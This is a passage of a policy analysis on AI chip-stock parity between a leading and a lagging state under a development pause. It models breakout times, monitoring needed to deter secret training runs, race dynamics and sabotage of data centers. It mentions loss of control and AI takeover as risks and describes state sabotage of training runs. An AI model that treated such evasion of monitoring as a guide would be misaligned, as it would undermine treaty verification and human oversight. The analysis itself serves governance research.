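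Finding host countries might be easier. One reader quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers. Answering the same doubt, Kokotajlo says that another country could take them and that hosts would gain money and influence.

The authors are not firmly committed to growing chip stocks. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with Forethought's alternative, which would ban new data centers and let algorithms advance. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) thinks that limiting AI mainly through computing power would be easier to enforce than the published plan. He lists "GPU Arms Control", in which countries limit their stock or supply of chips, among the possible rivals to Plan A that nobody has yet worked out in similar detail.

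### Why larger equal forces can be steadier

Cold War strategists also had reason to prefer large equal forces to small ones. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a limit on missiles would be more stable the more missiles it allowed. He and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that a few hidden weapons matter more when the permitted forces are small, so low limits need stricter inspection.

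The argument depends on how many missiles survive a first strike:

**surviving missiles = defender's missiles − (attacker's missiles × missiles destroyed by each)**

Suppose that each attacking missile destroys half a missile on average, and that a state will not attack if 100 or more of its rival's missiles would survive to hit back. A state that wants to strike first must then cheat by secretly building enough extra missiles to leave the rival with fewer than 100.

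| Missiles allowed per side | Missiles the attacker must exceed | Secret missiles needed | As a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 300 | 50 | 20% |
| 500 | 800 | 300 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 80% |

Fifty secret missiles would be nearly enough for a first strike if the limit were 250, but would make almost no difference if it were 1,000.

Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito built a mathematical model of this reasoning in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984). They plotted one state's missiles against the other's and marked the region where both have enough to deter an attack. An arms race that moves both states into this region makes war less likely, and disarmament that moves them out of it can make war more likely.

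The result holds only if leaders fear retaliation, the number of hidden weapons does not grow along with the limit, and each missile destroys fewer than one enemy missile on average. If each missile destroyed two, for instance because it carried several warheads, an equal force could never survive a first strike, however large it was. The argument covers only deliberate attacks, and larger forces create more opportunities for accidents.

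Only part of this carries over to AI. Chips don't destroy other chips, and a stock of chips does not retaliate. Mutually assured compute destruction tries to supply the missing threat, but it does so by making each side's assets vulnerable, whereas the missile argument needs them to survive. What does carry over is the arithmetic of cheating. Suppose one side in the worked example hides half a million H100e on top of its permitted stock and begins the forbidden training run:

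| Ceiling per side | Violator's extra chips | Violator's breakout time | Lead if the rival starts the same day | Lead if the rival starts 20 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million H100e | 25% | 116 days | 29 days | 49 days |
| 5 million | 10% | 53 days | 5 days | 25 days |
| 10 million | 5% | 28 days | 1 day | 21 days |

A high ceiling makes hidden chips much less useful for getting ahead. The benefit shrinks if the rival needs 20 days to discover the violation, because no ceiling can reduce the lead below that delay. The rival can limit the lead only by starting a forbidden run of its own. Limiting the lead matters a great deal if the main danger is that one state will dominate the other, but a second run makes things worse if the main danger is that people will lose control of the AI.

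The figures also depend on the hidden stock staying the same size. If smugglers divert a fixed share of all chips produced, the hidden stock grows with the ceiling, and the cheater's percentage advantage does not fall. Leveling up therefore needs inspectors who can track new chips from the factory. The AI Futures Project expects them to do this, and estimates that they would miss only about 1.5% of the chips that already exist.

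Large declared chip stocks also help against the secret project with 100,000 chips that worried one of Plan A's authors. Kokotajlo argues that if such a project could reach superintelligence in two years, the declared projects could probably do it in a few months, so they could adjust their speed to stay ahead. But a large declared stock offers little protection if they can stay ahead only by building something dangerous sooner.

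### How the lagging state could get its chips

In the worked example, the lagging state needs another 8 million H100e to match the leading state. Where it gets them affects how long this takes and what the leading state can do about a violation.

| Source | Time to add 8 million H100e | What the leading state can withdraw | What the lagging state keeps if the deal collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic manufacture | Until 2030 or later | Foreign memory and machinery | Chips and factories |
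| Purchase | About a year | Future deliveries | Chips already delivered |
| Purchase of chips that need codes | About a year, once such chips exist | Deliveries and the use of every chip | Chips it cannot use, unless it defeats the codes |
| Rented access | Very quick if owners rent out existing chips | All access | Nothing |

China would probably prefer to make its own chips. Friedman describes technological self-reliance as essential to the Communist Party's plans for security and growth. The industry ministry has set a target of 9,800 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second) of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to OODA Loop's *China targets fourfold boost in AI computing capacity by 2030*. That equals about 10 million H100e if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, and about 5 million if it counts 8-bit ones. If the target is in 16-bit operations, meeting it would bring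 China to the 10 million ceiling by 2030, but only if its factories did far better than the forecasts for Huawei suggest or foreign suppliers filled the gap. The leading state would also have to stop adding computing capacity in the meantime. Domestic manufacture gives the leading state the least protection, because the lagging state could use its factories to build beyond the ceiling if the deal failed.

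Buying chips from the leading state's companies would be much faster. At the pace of its deliveries to Google in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone could supply 8 million H100e in a year. The seller would know how many chips it had delivered, which would give inspectors a reliable starting count. They could check the data centers in person, or use devices on the chips that report the chips' location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors have access to the sites.

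Legal sales might also reduce smuggling, because Chinese companies that could buy chips openly would have less reason to pay smugglers. Kokotajlo warns that smuggling could ruin a deal both governments want, because if even Beijing doesn't know where some chips are, it can't prove that it has no secret project.

Selling only older chips would not remove the danger, because a large enough stock of them could still carry out a forbidden training run, though it would need more electricity. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented chip clusters in December 2025 mainly used Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Developers have kept using each generation to train leading models for about four years.

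Rented access would let Chinese companies use the chips for ordinary work while the leading state kept the power to switch them off. This is the safest arrangement for the leading state, but it doesn't really create parity, because only the leading state would still have breakout capacity after a violation was discovered. Beijing would also have to trust Washington not to cut off its industries during an unrelated dispute.

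The two governments could combine these methods. China could rent chips at first, then buy chips that need codes once inspectors had shown they could track them. Each step would give China more secure access to computing power, and Washington could stop before selling chips it couldn't switch off.

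## How each route changes the time to answer a breakout

The worked example starts both states from the same knowledge and compares only how fast their chips finish one training run. In reality, the lagging state starts with weaker models and improves them partly by learning from the leading state. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper from Texas A&M University, Gan (2026) includes both facts in a model of a mutual pause and calculates how long each state would have to answer if the other secretly resumed development.

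In the main example, a lagging state six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With the leader's computing power, it would need only 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement to hold at the assumed monitoring cost. This counts against letting the lagging state build up, though how much depends on untested assumptions.

### How the lagging state catches up

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader pauses at 0, and the lagging state is slightly below that.

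The lagging state advances in two ways. Its own research adds an amount *a* each month. It also gains from diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader, for instance through published or stolen algorithms. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G* each month:

**monthly progress = a + δG**

Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less and less to learn from it, so the last stretch depends on the lagging state's own research. Starting from a gap of G₀, the time to catch up is

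**T\* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a**

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *u* is the lagging state's rate of progress from the leader divided by its rate of progress from its own research, at the moment of the halt. If *u* is 4, it is gaining four times as much from the leader.

The formula shows why a six-month lead can take a year to close. If the lagging state was keeping pace before the halt, its catch-up time is its lag multiplied by (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*. That factor is 1 for a state that learns nothing from the leader and about 2 when *u* is 3.9.

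Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months. The proposal estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the output of American models. These are judgments, and the group wrote the proposal in about a week. Gan infers from them that diffusion supplies 81% of the lagging state's initial progress, a share nobody has measured directly.

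The formula holds research speed constant. In the full model, computing power doubles every six months even while both states comply. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. A breakout that starts later therefore uses more computing power and takes less time, even though the visible gap between the two states' models hasn't changed. After a two-year pause, the catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 5.74 months.

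Gan's growth rate is somewhat fast. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which means it doubled about every seven and a half months.

### How much monitoring the two states need and will pay for

Gan then asks whether both states would agree to a pause and keep to it. He gives each state the same four payoffs:

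| Outcome for a state | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Each state gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing. Of this, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. But a state gains even more by breaking out if the other side doesn't notice.

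Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring uncovers a breakout, in findings per month, and *w* the response window in months. A violator escapes discovery throughout the window with probability e^(−mw). If inspectors find the breakout in time, the other state restarts, and the violator ends up in a race worth 1.0. Breaking out stops being worthwhile when

**m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383**

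The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

*m* also has an upper limit, because each unit of *m* lowers each state's payoff by 27 on the same scale, and neither state will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

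| Months into the pause | Lagging state's catch-up time | Findings per month needed | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window after 18.9 months, whereas Plan A's pause would last five years. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that point, but both states would rather race than pay for the inspections.

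How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, it can hold until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, but at double the cost it can't begin. Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader needs time to restart its program, because the delay uses up part of the window. It can last until month 14.8 with a one-month delay and month 10.9 with a two-month delay. An agreement that also required the lagging state to match the leader's safety research would last until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both states.

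Detection standards would also have to tighten over time. A promise to find any breakout within ten months would be enough on the first day, but a year later the lagging state could overtake the leader in 8.6 months.

In this model, Gan's minimum monitoring deters a rational government because a breakout would gain it nothing on average. But on the first day, that monitoring finds only 32% of breakouts in time, and the other 68% succeed. To hold the chance of success to 10%, the two states would need 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either would pay for. Anyone who thinks a single successful breakout could be catastrophic should want much more monitoring than this minimum.

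### A lagging state with the leader's computing power

Gan next brings the two states closer in computing power while keeping the lagging state six months behind. He increases the lagging state's own research and reduces diffusion. When diffusion supplies 41% of the lagging state's initial progress instead of 81%, that state catches up in 7.6 months, and cooperation can hold only until month 2.5.

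In the most extreme case, the lagging state has the leader's full research capacity and learns nothing from it. It catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Since 4.4 months is below the critical window of 6.89 months, the required monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth from the first day.

Halving the baseline cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to 3.45 months, which could allow cooperation to begin. But Gan's equations imply that cooperation would then last only about five months if chip stocks kept growing.

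A larger lead in capability can make up for a smaller lead in chips. Without diffusion, and at the baseline monitoring cost, the leader needs the following head start for an agreement to begin:

| Lagging state's computing power | Capability lead needed |
|---|---|
| Equal to the leader's | 11.6 months |
| Half the leader's | 7.3 months |
| A quarter of the leader's | 4.9 months |

The American lead of 4 to 8 months would probably be enough against a rival with a quarter of America's computing power, but it is much too short against a rival with the same amount.

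### Applying the model to the two routes

The calculations below apply Gan's equations both to cutting the leader's chip stock and to building up the lagging state's, a comparison Gan doesn't make. They use the worked example, in which the leading state starts with five times as many chips.

Leveling up would multiply the lagging state's stock by five, which would otherwise take almost 14 months at Gan's growth rate. A lagging state that received the chips on the first day of the pause would therefore start with the stock it would otherwise have had 14 months later. Its catch-up time would be about 8.1 months instead of 12, and cooperation could hold for about five months instead of 19. With the estimated real stocks, about 15 million H100e for the leader and 2 million for the lagging state, leveling up would remove more than 17 of the 19 months.

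These figures are longer than the 4.4 months in Gan's extreme case because they assume the lagging state keeps its other handicaps. In his main example, the lagging state does as much research of its own as the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. China's computing power is a far larger share of the leader's, about 13% if it holds the roughly 2 million H100e that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies. Other weaknesses, such as slower chips, fewer chips assigned to research or less efficient methods, would have to explain the difference. If leveling up also removed those weaknesses, the catch-up time would fall towards 4.4 months.

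Leveling down gives the lagging state no chips, so its catch-up time is still 12 months on the first day. Instead, it slows a breakout by the leader. With a fifth of its chips, the leader would do research at about 45% of its former speed, so progress that would have taken 12 months would take about 20.

Cutting the leader's chips also slows its restart after inspectors find a breakout. To stay ahead, the restarted leader must advance at least as fast as the lagging state, whose research runs at 13% of the leader's former pace in the main example. A leader working at 45% of its former pace can easily do that. It would have to put 4.3% of its remaining chips into research, compared with 0.86% before the cut. If chips were the only difference between the two states, however, the leader would have to commit as many chips to research as the lagging state did to keep its lead.

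A leader that needed its sealed chips for the restart would be worse off. If bringing them back took a month, that would shorten the supportable cooperation by about four months. Leveling down is therefore safest if the leader can answer a breakout with the chips it still has running.

A fixed ceiling does more for the response window than the choice of route may suggest, because the window in Gan's model shrinks only as stocks grow. His equations give the following catch-up times with and without growth:

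| Lagging state's position | Stocks keep growing | Stocks stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Present chips, as under leveling down | 12.0 months | 15.1 months |
| Five times the chips, as under leveling up | 8.1 months | 9.7 months |
| The leader's full research capacity, no diffusion | 4.4 months | 5.1 months |

In the first two rows, the time to answer a breakout stays above the critical window indefinitely if chip stocks are fixed and algorithms don't improve. But algorithms probably will improve. If the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite continues and has the same effect as adding chips, cooperation could hold for about two years under leveling down and about seven months under leveling up.

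Fixed stocks might also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this progress as partly a product of investment in computing power. If that is right, both periods would be longer. But the assumption also rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, the case many supporters of a pause fear most, so the benefit would be smallest there.

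The model also gives a good reason for parity, whichever way the states reach it. Under Gan's payoffs, a state that discovers a breakout gains from restarting only if it expects to get more than a third of the control over the race's outcome. A lagging state with a fifth of the chips might expect less and give up. The leader could then break out without fearing that the other state would restart, so monitoring would not deter it.

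A state that expects to do badly in an open race also has more reason to try a secret one. If the leader would win 60% of the control and the lagging state 40%, the critical window rises from 6.89 months to 11.15. If equal chips made the split even, the two states would need 4.3 months less response time, slightly more than the 3.9 months that leveling up takes away. Leveling down would bring the same benefit without the loss. Gan doesn't link the split to chip stocks, and nobody knows how strong the link is, but the effect could cancel much of the harm from leveling up.

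### What counts as a decisive breakout

All these dates depend on when a breakout counts as decisive. For the lagging state, Gan uses the moment it overtakes the leader's halted model. That choice makes sense if even a temporary lead is dangerous, for instance because a state could use it for a cyberattack.

If only the first state to reach the top of the capability scale wins, the main example looks very different, because the lagging state's breakout would fail even if nobody noticed it. Suppose the lagging state breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months. The lagging state overtakes the leader's halted model after a year, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top first, in month 39.6. The lagging state would get there around month 45, helped at the end by learning from the leader again.

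Leveling up could reverse that result. If the lagging state had five times the chips and stocks kept growing, it would reach the top around month 36, just before the leader was due to restart. If both stocks stayed fixed at the ceiling, the leader would win again, by about nine months. A government that favors leveling up should therefore give high priority to keeping the ceiling fixed.

When the two states have equal models, overtaking is useless as a test, because any secret progress puts the violator ahead at once. Gan asks instead how much progress would give it a decisive lead, measured in months of development at full speed:

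| Progress that makes a breakout decisive | How long cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| 6 months | It cannot begin |
| 9 months | Until month 5.7 |
| 12 months | Until month 12.4 |
| 18 months | Until month 22.8 |

Nobody knows which row is right. The uncertainty also affects the main example, where Gan assumes that the lagging state always has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the agreement fails at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. Leveling down would help, because a smaller stock of chips slows the leader's breakout. By Gan's equations, the leader could then comply until about month 26, so the lagging state's catch-up time would again limit the agreement to 18.9 months.

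The payoffs are equally uncertain. Gan has no evidence for how much governments value survival or control, and his monitoring cost is illustrative. In his simulation of the full scenario, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A leader that believed this figure would rather let the lagging state overtake it than restart. Its threat to restart would become credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research had made a race less deadly, and cooperation could hold only from then until month 10.4.

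Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and he counts the cost of inspections but not the secrets they may expose. Even when all his conditions hold, a race remains possible, because each state will race if it expects the other to. The dates, which he describes as boundaries that follow from his inputs, are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. Giving the lagging state more chips shortens its catch-up time under any plausible inputs.

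### Equal chip stocks with unequal breakout times

Two states with the same number of chips could still take different amounts of time to break out, most obviously because one may already have stronger models, which help researchers build better ones. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on LessWrong in September 2026, suggests that a state with a better permitted model might break out as fast as a state with a weaker model and twice as many chips. In the worked example, this advantage would cut the leader's time after leveling down from 145 days to about 72. To match that, the lagging state would need 4 million H100e against the leader's 2 million.

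*AI breakout time* recommends setting limits on models and chips together so that the estimated breakout time is two to three years. Because the estimate could easily be wrong, this margin is meant to leave at least one year in practice. The essay also proposes deleting the most advanced existing models if necessary, and lowering the limit on chips if someone releases a model above the permitted level. Deleting models would have a limited effect, because the essay estimates that the best models anyone can download are only six to eight months behind the leaders. Still, it would narrow the difference between the two states without destroying any chips.

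Algorithms have a similar effect, and they spread more easily than chips. In the main example, halving their diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If leveling up had reduced the catch-up time to 9.7 months under fixed ceilings, halving diffusion would bring it back to about 12. Better security at American AI companies could therefore restore almost half of the time lost to the extra chips. Plan A would instead increase diffusion by requiring companies to publish their research.

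The lagging state may have an advantage in electricity. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American national project could gather about 27 million H100e, but treats power as a separate constraint. At the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 used earlier, those chips would need about 38 gigawatts. JPMorganChase counts a vast energy infrastructure among China's strengths. If both states held 10 million H100e and only China could run all of them at once, China would have the shorter breakout time.

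### Factories and the ability to rebuild

Chip factories can make equal stockpiles of chips unequal. The leading state's companies buy chips from a far larger industry. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the performance of an H100, and on paper each Nvidia chip will be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027.

China is limited mainly by memory, since it could make far more processors than it has the memory to finish. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, could process 60,000 advanced silicon wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production would therefore quickly narrow the gap between the two industries.

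A factory that starts from nothing would be too slow to help in a short breakout. Analysts at JP Morgan, quoted in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, estimate that SMIC needs about six months to turn a wafer into a finished chip and two more to package and assemble it. A violator that ordered new chips on the first day would therefore receive them after about eight months, but in the worked example, a state with 2 million H100e would finish its forbidden run in under five months.

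Factories that are already running are another matter, because chips at every stage of production are waiting to be finished. Suppose the leading state receives a million new H100e a month, roughly the rate at which it could replace the 8 million chips removed in the worked example. The lagging state receives 4% as many. If each state puts every new chip straight into the forbidden run, their breakout times are:

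| Starting stock per side | Leading state | Lagging state | Either state without new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million H100e | 85 days | 138 days | 145 days |
| 10 million H100e | 28 days | 29 days | 29 days |

Production hardly matters at the high ceiling, because each state already has enough chips to finish within a month. At the low ceiling, greater production would let the leading state finish 53 days earlier, even though both states start with the same stock. Leveling down therefore depends heavily on a production cap like the one in the MIRI draft.

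The difference would keep growing if the agreement collapsed and both states rebuilt openly. At these rates, the lagging state would have only about 2.3 million H100e when the leading state got back to 10 million. Rebuilding could take longer than this because, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* finds, delays add up and lengthen as projects get larger. The leading state would also depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which China could blockade.

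## What each route does to total global risk

People who want chip limits disagree about what harm a breakout would do. Some think AI becomes dangerous once anyone builds a system above a certain capability, whoever builds it. Others fear that one state will gain enough of an advantage to dominate the rest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry about both, because a state that loses control of its AI endangers every country, while one that controls a very powerful AI threatens its rivals' survival.

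### A fixed threshold or a relative advantage

If danger begins at a fixed threshold, total risk depends on how many chips exist and how many actors could cross that threshold. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario puts the chance of extinction, or of losing any real control over the future, at 98% if the major laboratories continue roughly as they have. On that view, which country has more chips hardly matters, and the commenter concludes that the world should have as few as possible.

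If danger comes from one state's advantage over another, the ratio between their stocks of chips matters most, and either route can make the stocks equal. Forethought fears that a decisive Chinese lead would probably produce a single global dictator, but it judges that Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

The worked example shows how the two views rank the arrangements. A project with a million H100e would need about 290 days to finish the forbidden training run, and the world's chip stock limits how many such projects could exist at once. The table also counts the states that could finish the run within 60 days, an arbitrary figure for how long the rest of the world might need to stop them.

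| Arrangement | Projects of a million H100e the world could supply | States able to finish within 60 days | Ratio of stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 12 | 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Leveling down | 4 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 5 million | 10 | 2 | 1 to 1 |
| Leveling up | 20 | 2 | 1 to 1 |

Someone who cares only about the ratio has no reason to prefer any of the three agreements, but someone who fears a fixed threshold should prefer leveling down. They should be wary even of the common ceiling, which removes chips from the world but lets a second state cross the threshold quickly. If each state able to cross it had a 5% chance of trying in any year, the chance of at least one attempt in ten years would be 40% with one such state and 64% with two.

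This ranking depends on a high compute threshold for the dangerous run. If the run needed only a hundredth of the compute, the lagging state could finish it in a day and a half with the chips it already has, and every row would show two states able to finish it.

The risk a second program adds also depends on whether the first state to finish can make the other's program safe or stop it. With a 24-month mutual pause, Gan's simulation gives a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first state to finish ends the danger from both programs, and 79% if both programs run to completion. The second figure is higher partly because he assumes that the lagging state learns about safety only half as fast.

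### Close rivals and safety

The two dangers are connected, because a state that fears its rival's advantage may take risks that endanger everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

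A success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader's project succeeds with probability *s*. The second team stops competing once losing is worth at least as much as winning, which lets the leader choose

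**leader's safety = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1**

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster when *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster when *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Rivals that can see each other therefore take more risk as the gap between them narrows. The model's extreme result, certain disaster at a gap of zero, comes from assuming that the slightest advantage always wins.

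The size of the gap doesn't matter if each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams then expect to win even if they are careful, while weak teams neglect safety. A disaster becomes likely only when every team is weak, because otherwise a strong and careful team wins.

Both routes close the gap, so this part of the model counts against parity itself and doesn't favor either route. The routes do differ in the number of teams. With full enmity, public information and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the best two of five are usually closer together. (With private information and a wide enough spread of capability, extra teams lower the risk, since a weak winner becomes less likely.) 80,000 Hours lists spreading AI to many companies and countries as one of the four principles of Plan A, so if that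 agreement failed, the race would have many more entrants than today's. Leveling up between two states alone would not add entrants.

### When a lagging state gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a close race can also be safer than an uneven one. In its model, two states learn about a risky technology over time, moving through three levels of knowledge and fully mastering it at the third. Until then, each state can wait or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at the second level can also choose a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version gives its owner a better chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

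Suppose the leader is at the second level and its rival is at the first. A rival that does not much mind losing, or whose technology is too weak to win, waits until it catches up. The two states then compete as close rivals, so the risk rises. But a rival that dreads losing and has a fair chance of winning takes the risk immediately, with technology it barely understands. Catching up makes that state more careful, because it can get the same performance more safely. In one numerical example, each of its attempts has an 11% chance of causing a disaster before it catches up and a 1% chance afterward.

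The result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore reverses when enmity is high and the lagging state is capable. China may be in that position, since its best models are only months behind American ones, but nobody has measured how much either government fears losing.

The model tracks knowledge, and chips are only one source of capability. If chips have a similar effect to knowledge, the two routes differ in the risk they create before parity. A buildup would make a lagging state that is too weak to gamble strong enough to do so while it is still behind. If the buildup collapsed halfway, it would do so at the worst moment. Cutting the leader's chips closes the gap without strengthening the lagging state, so it avoids this particular danger.

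Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how far apart great powers should be. Reducing enmity may work better, and in their model it never raises the risk.

They also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states avoid the most powerful version if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, they use it at every stage of the race. Research that lowered the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make each use safer but the race as a whole more dangerous. This weakens the argument that a buildup helps by giving the world more chips for safety research. The research does only good if inspectors can still stop either state from using the dangerous version. Otherwise, a modest improvement in safety could persuade a government to break out.

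### What rivals know about each other

In a real race, the stronger side can have bad luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add this to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, then

**chance that state 1 wins = e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))**

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. A side with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when *m* is 6 and 99% when *m* is 50.

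States cut safety more in decisive races, because a small gain in performance is more likely to bring victory. This effect is strongest between close rivals who can see each other. In the main simulation, which assumes high enmity, open information is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. In an indecisive race, a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to cut safety. Under secrecy, it might do so anyway in case its rival is also weak.

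The missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can mislead a state that thinks it is behind. Soviet leaders exaggerated their production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that they might have hundreds by 1959. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to its own 40. Yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

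An agreement on chips would replace much of this secrecy with declarations and inspections. That should reassure a lagging state that overestimates its rival. But if the states reach parity and the agreement then fails, each will know that the other is close behind, which is the most dangerous position in a decisive race.

Plan A would probably make such a race more decisive, because the published algorithms would include those the two governments considered too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a violator could start using all the banned methods almost immediately. With the methods known and the chips in place, little would depend on luck. If the agreement had also restricted research, a renewed race after leveling down would depend more on luck, because both states would still have discoveries to make.

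Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the losing state's tests can cause a disaster. Both states then choose less safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version is relevant to anyone who fears a fixed threshold, because the loser of a race to superintelligence could still lose control of its own system.

### The race models once an agreement binds both states

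None of these three models includes inspectors, penalties or a limit on chips. In all three, each state decides alone how much risk to take, which a working agreement would prevent. The models can still describe a race that follows an agreement's collapse, and they help explain why a government might sign one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race they describe, but do not model one.

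*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its technology and the lagging state gives up the most dangerous research. The bargain lasts without outside enforcement because the lagging state can start racing again if the leader stops sharing. Regular payments of money would fail because the lagging state would expect the leader to stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and would refuse the deal.

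When the rewards of winning are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. A lagging state that is close behind the leader may prefer to compete, and one that is far behind cannot make the leader keep its word. Narrowing a very large gap can therefore make an agreement more durable, even though a gap that narrow would be dangerous in an open race.

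Chips could serve as the shared technology. If the leader sold them in stages, the lagging state would remain able to resume the race, though the bargain might fail before the two stocks became equal. Cutting the leader's stock would also make the lagging state's threat to resume the race more credible, but it would give that state nothing it could use in return for its restraint.

### Monopoly and sabotage

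Keeping the present inequality is also dangerous. In the worked example without an agreement, the leading state finishes the forbidden run 116 days before the lagging state, even if both start on the same day. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a state with such a lead could develop weapons that locate its rival's nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or defenses that stop its rival's missiles. The threat of nuclear retaliation would then no longer protect the rival, and the leader would have what they call a strategic monopoly on power.

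A state that expects this may attack before it is too late. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to think similarly about AI, leading to a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt, at first perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run and in the extreme by bombing data centers. They argue that the AI powers are already in this standoff. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear what would trigger each response, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see what those data centers are doing.

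If MAIM worked reliably, the lagging state could stop a breakout without matching the leader's chips, so equal chip stocks would matter less. There are good reasons to doubt that MAIM would be reliable.

Fear of retaliation also protects the violator, because a government may leave its rival's data centers alone to save its own, as with Plan A's mutual threat. Forethought points out that the violator could also copy its model and new algorithms to another site before an attack.

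Destroyed chips are also easy to replace while the industry is growing. At the recent growth rate, a state that lost 90% of its chips would be back to its original stock in a little over eight months. The forbidden project might lose even less time. If it had been using a tenth of the country's chips, the government could give it all the remaining chips, and it would have as many as before.

A cap on chip production would make sabotage more effective. If factories could make only enough chips to replace the whole stock every five years, recovering from a 90% loss would take about four and a half years. But a state that had already broken the agreement would ignore the cap, so recovery would take that long only if its factories were physically too small to produce more.

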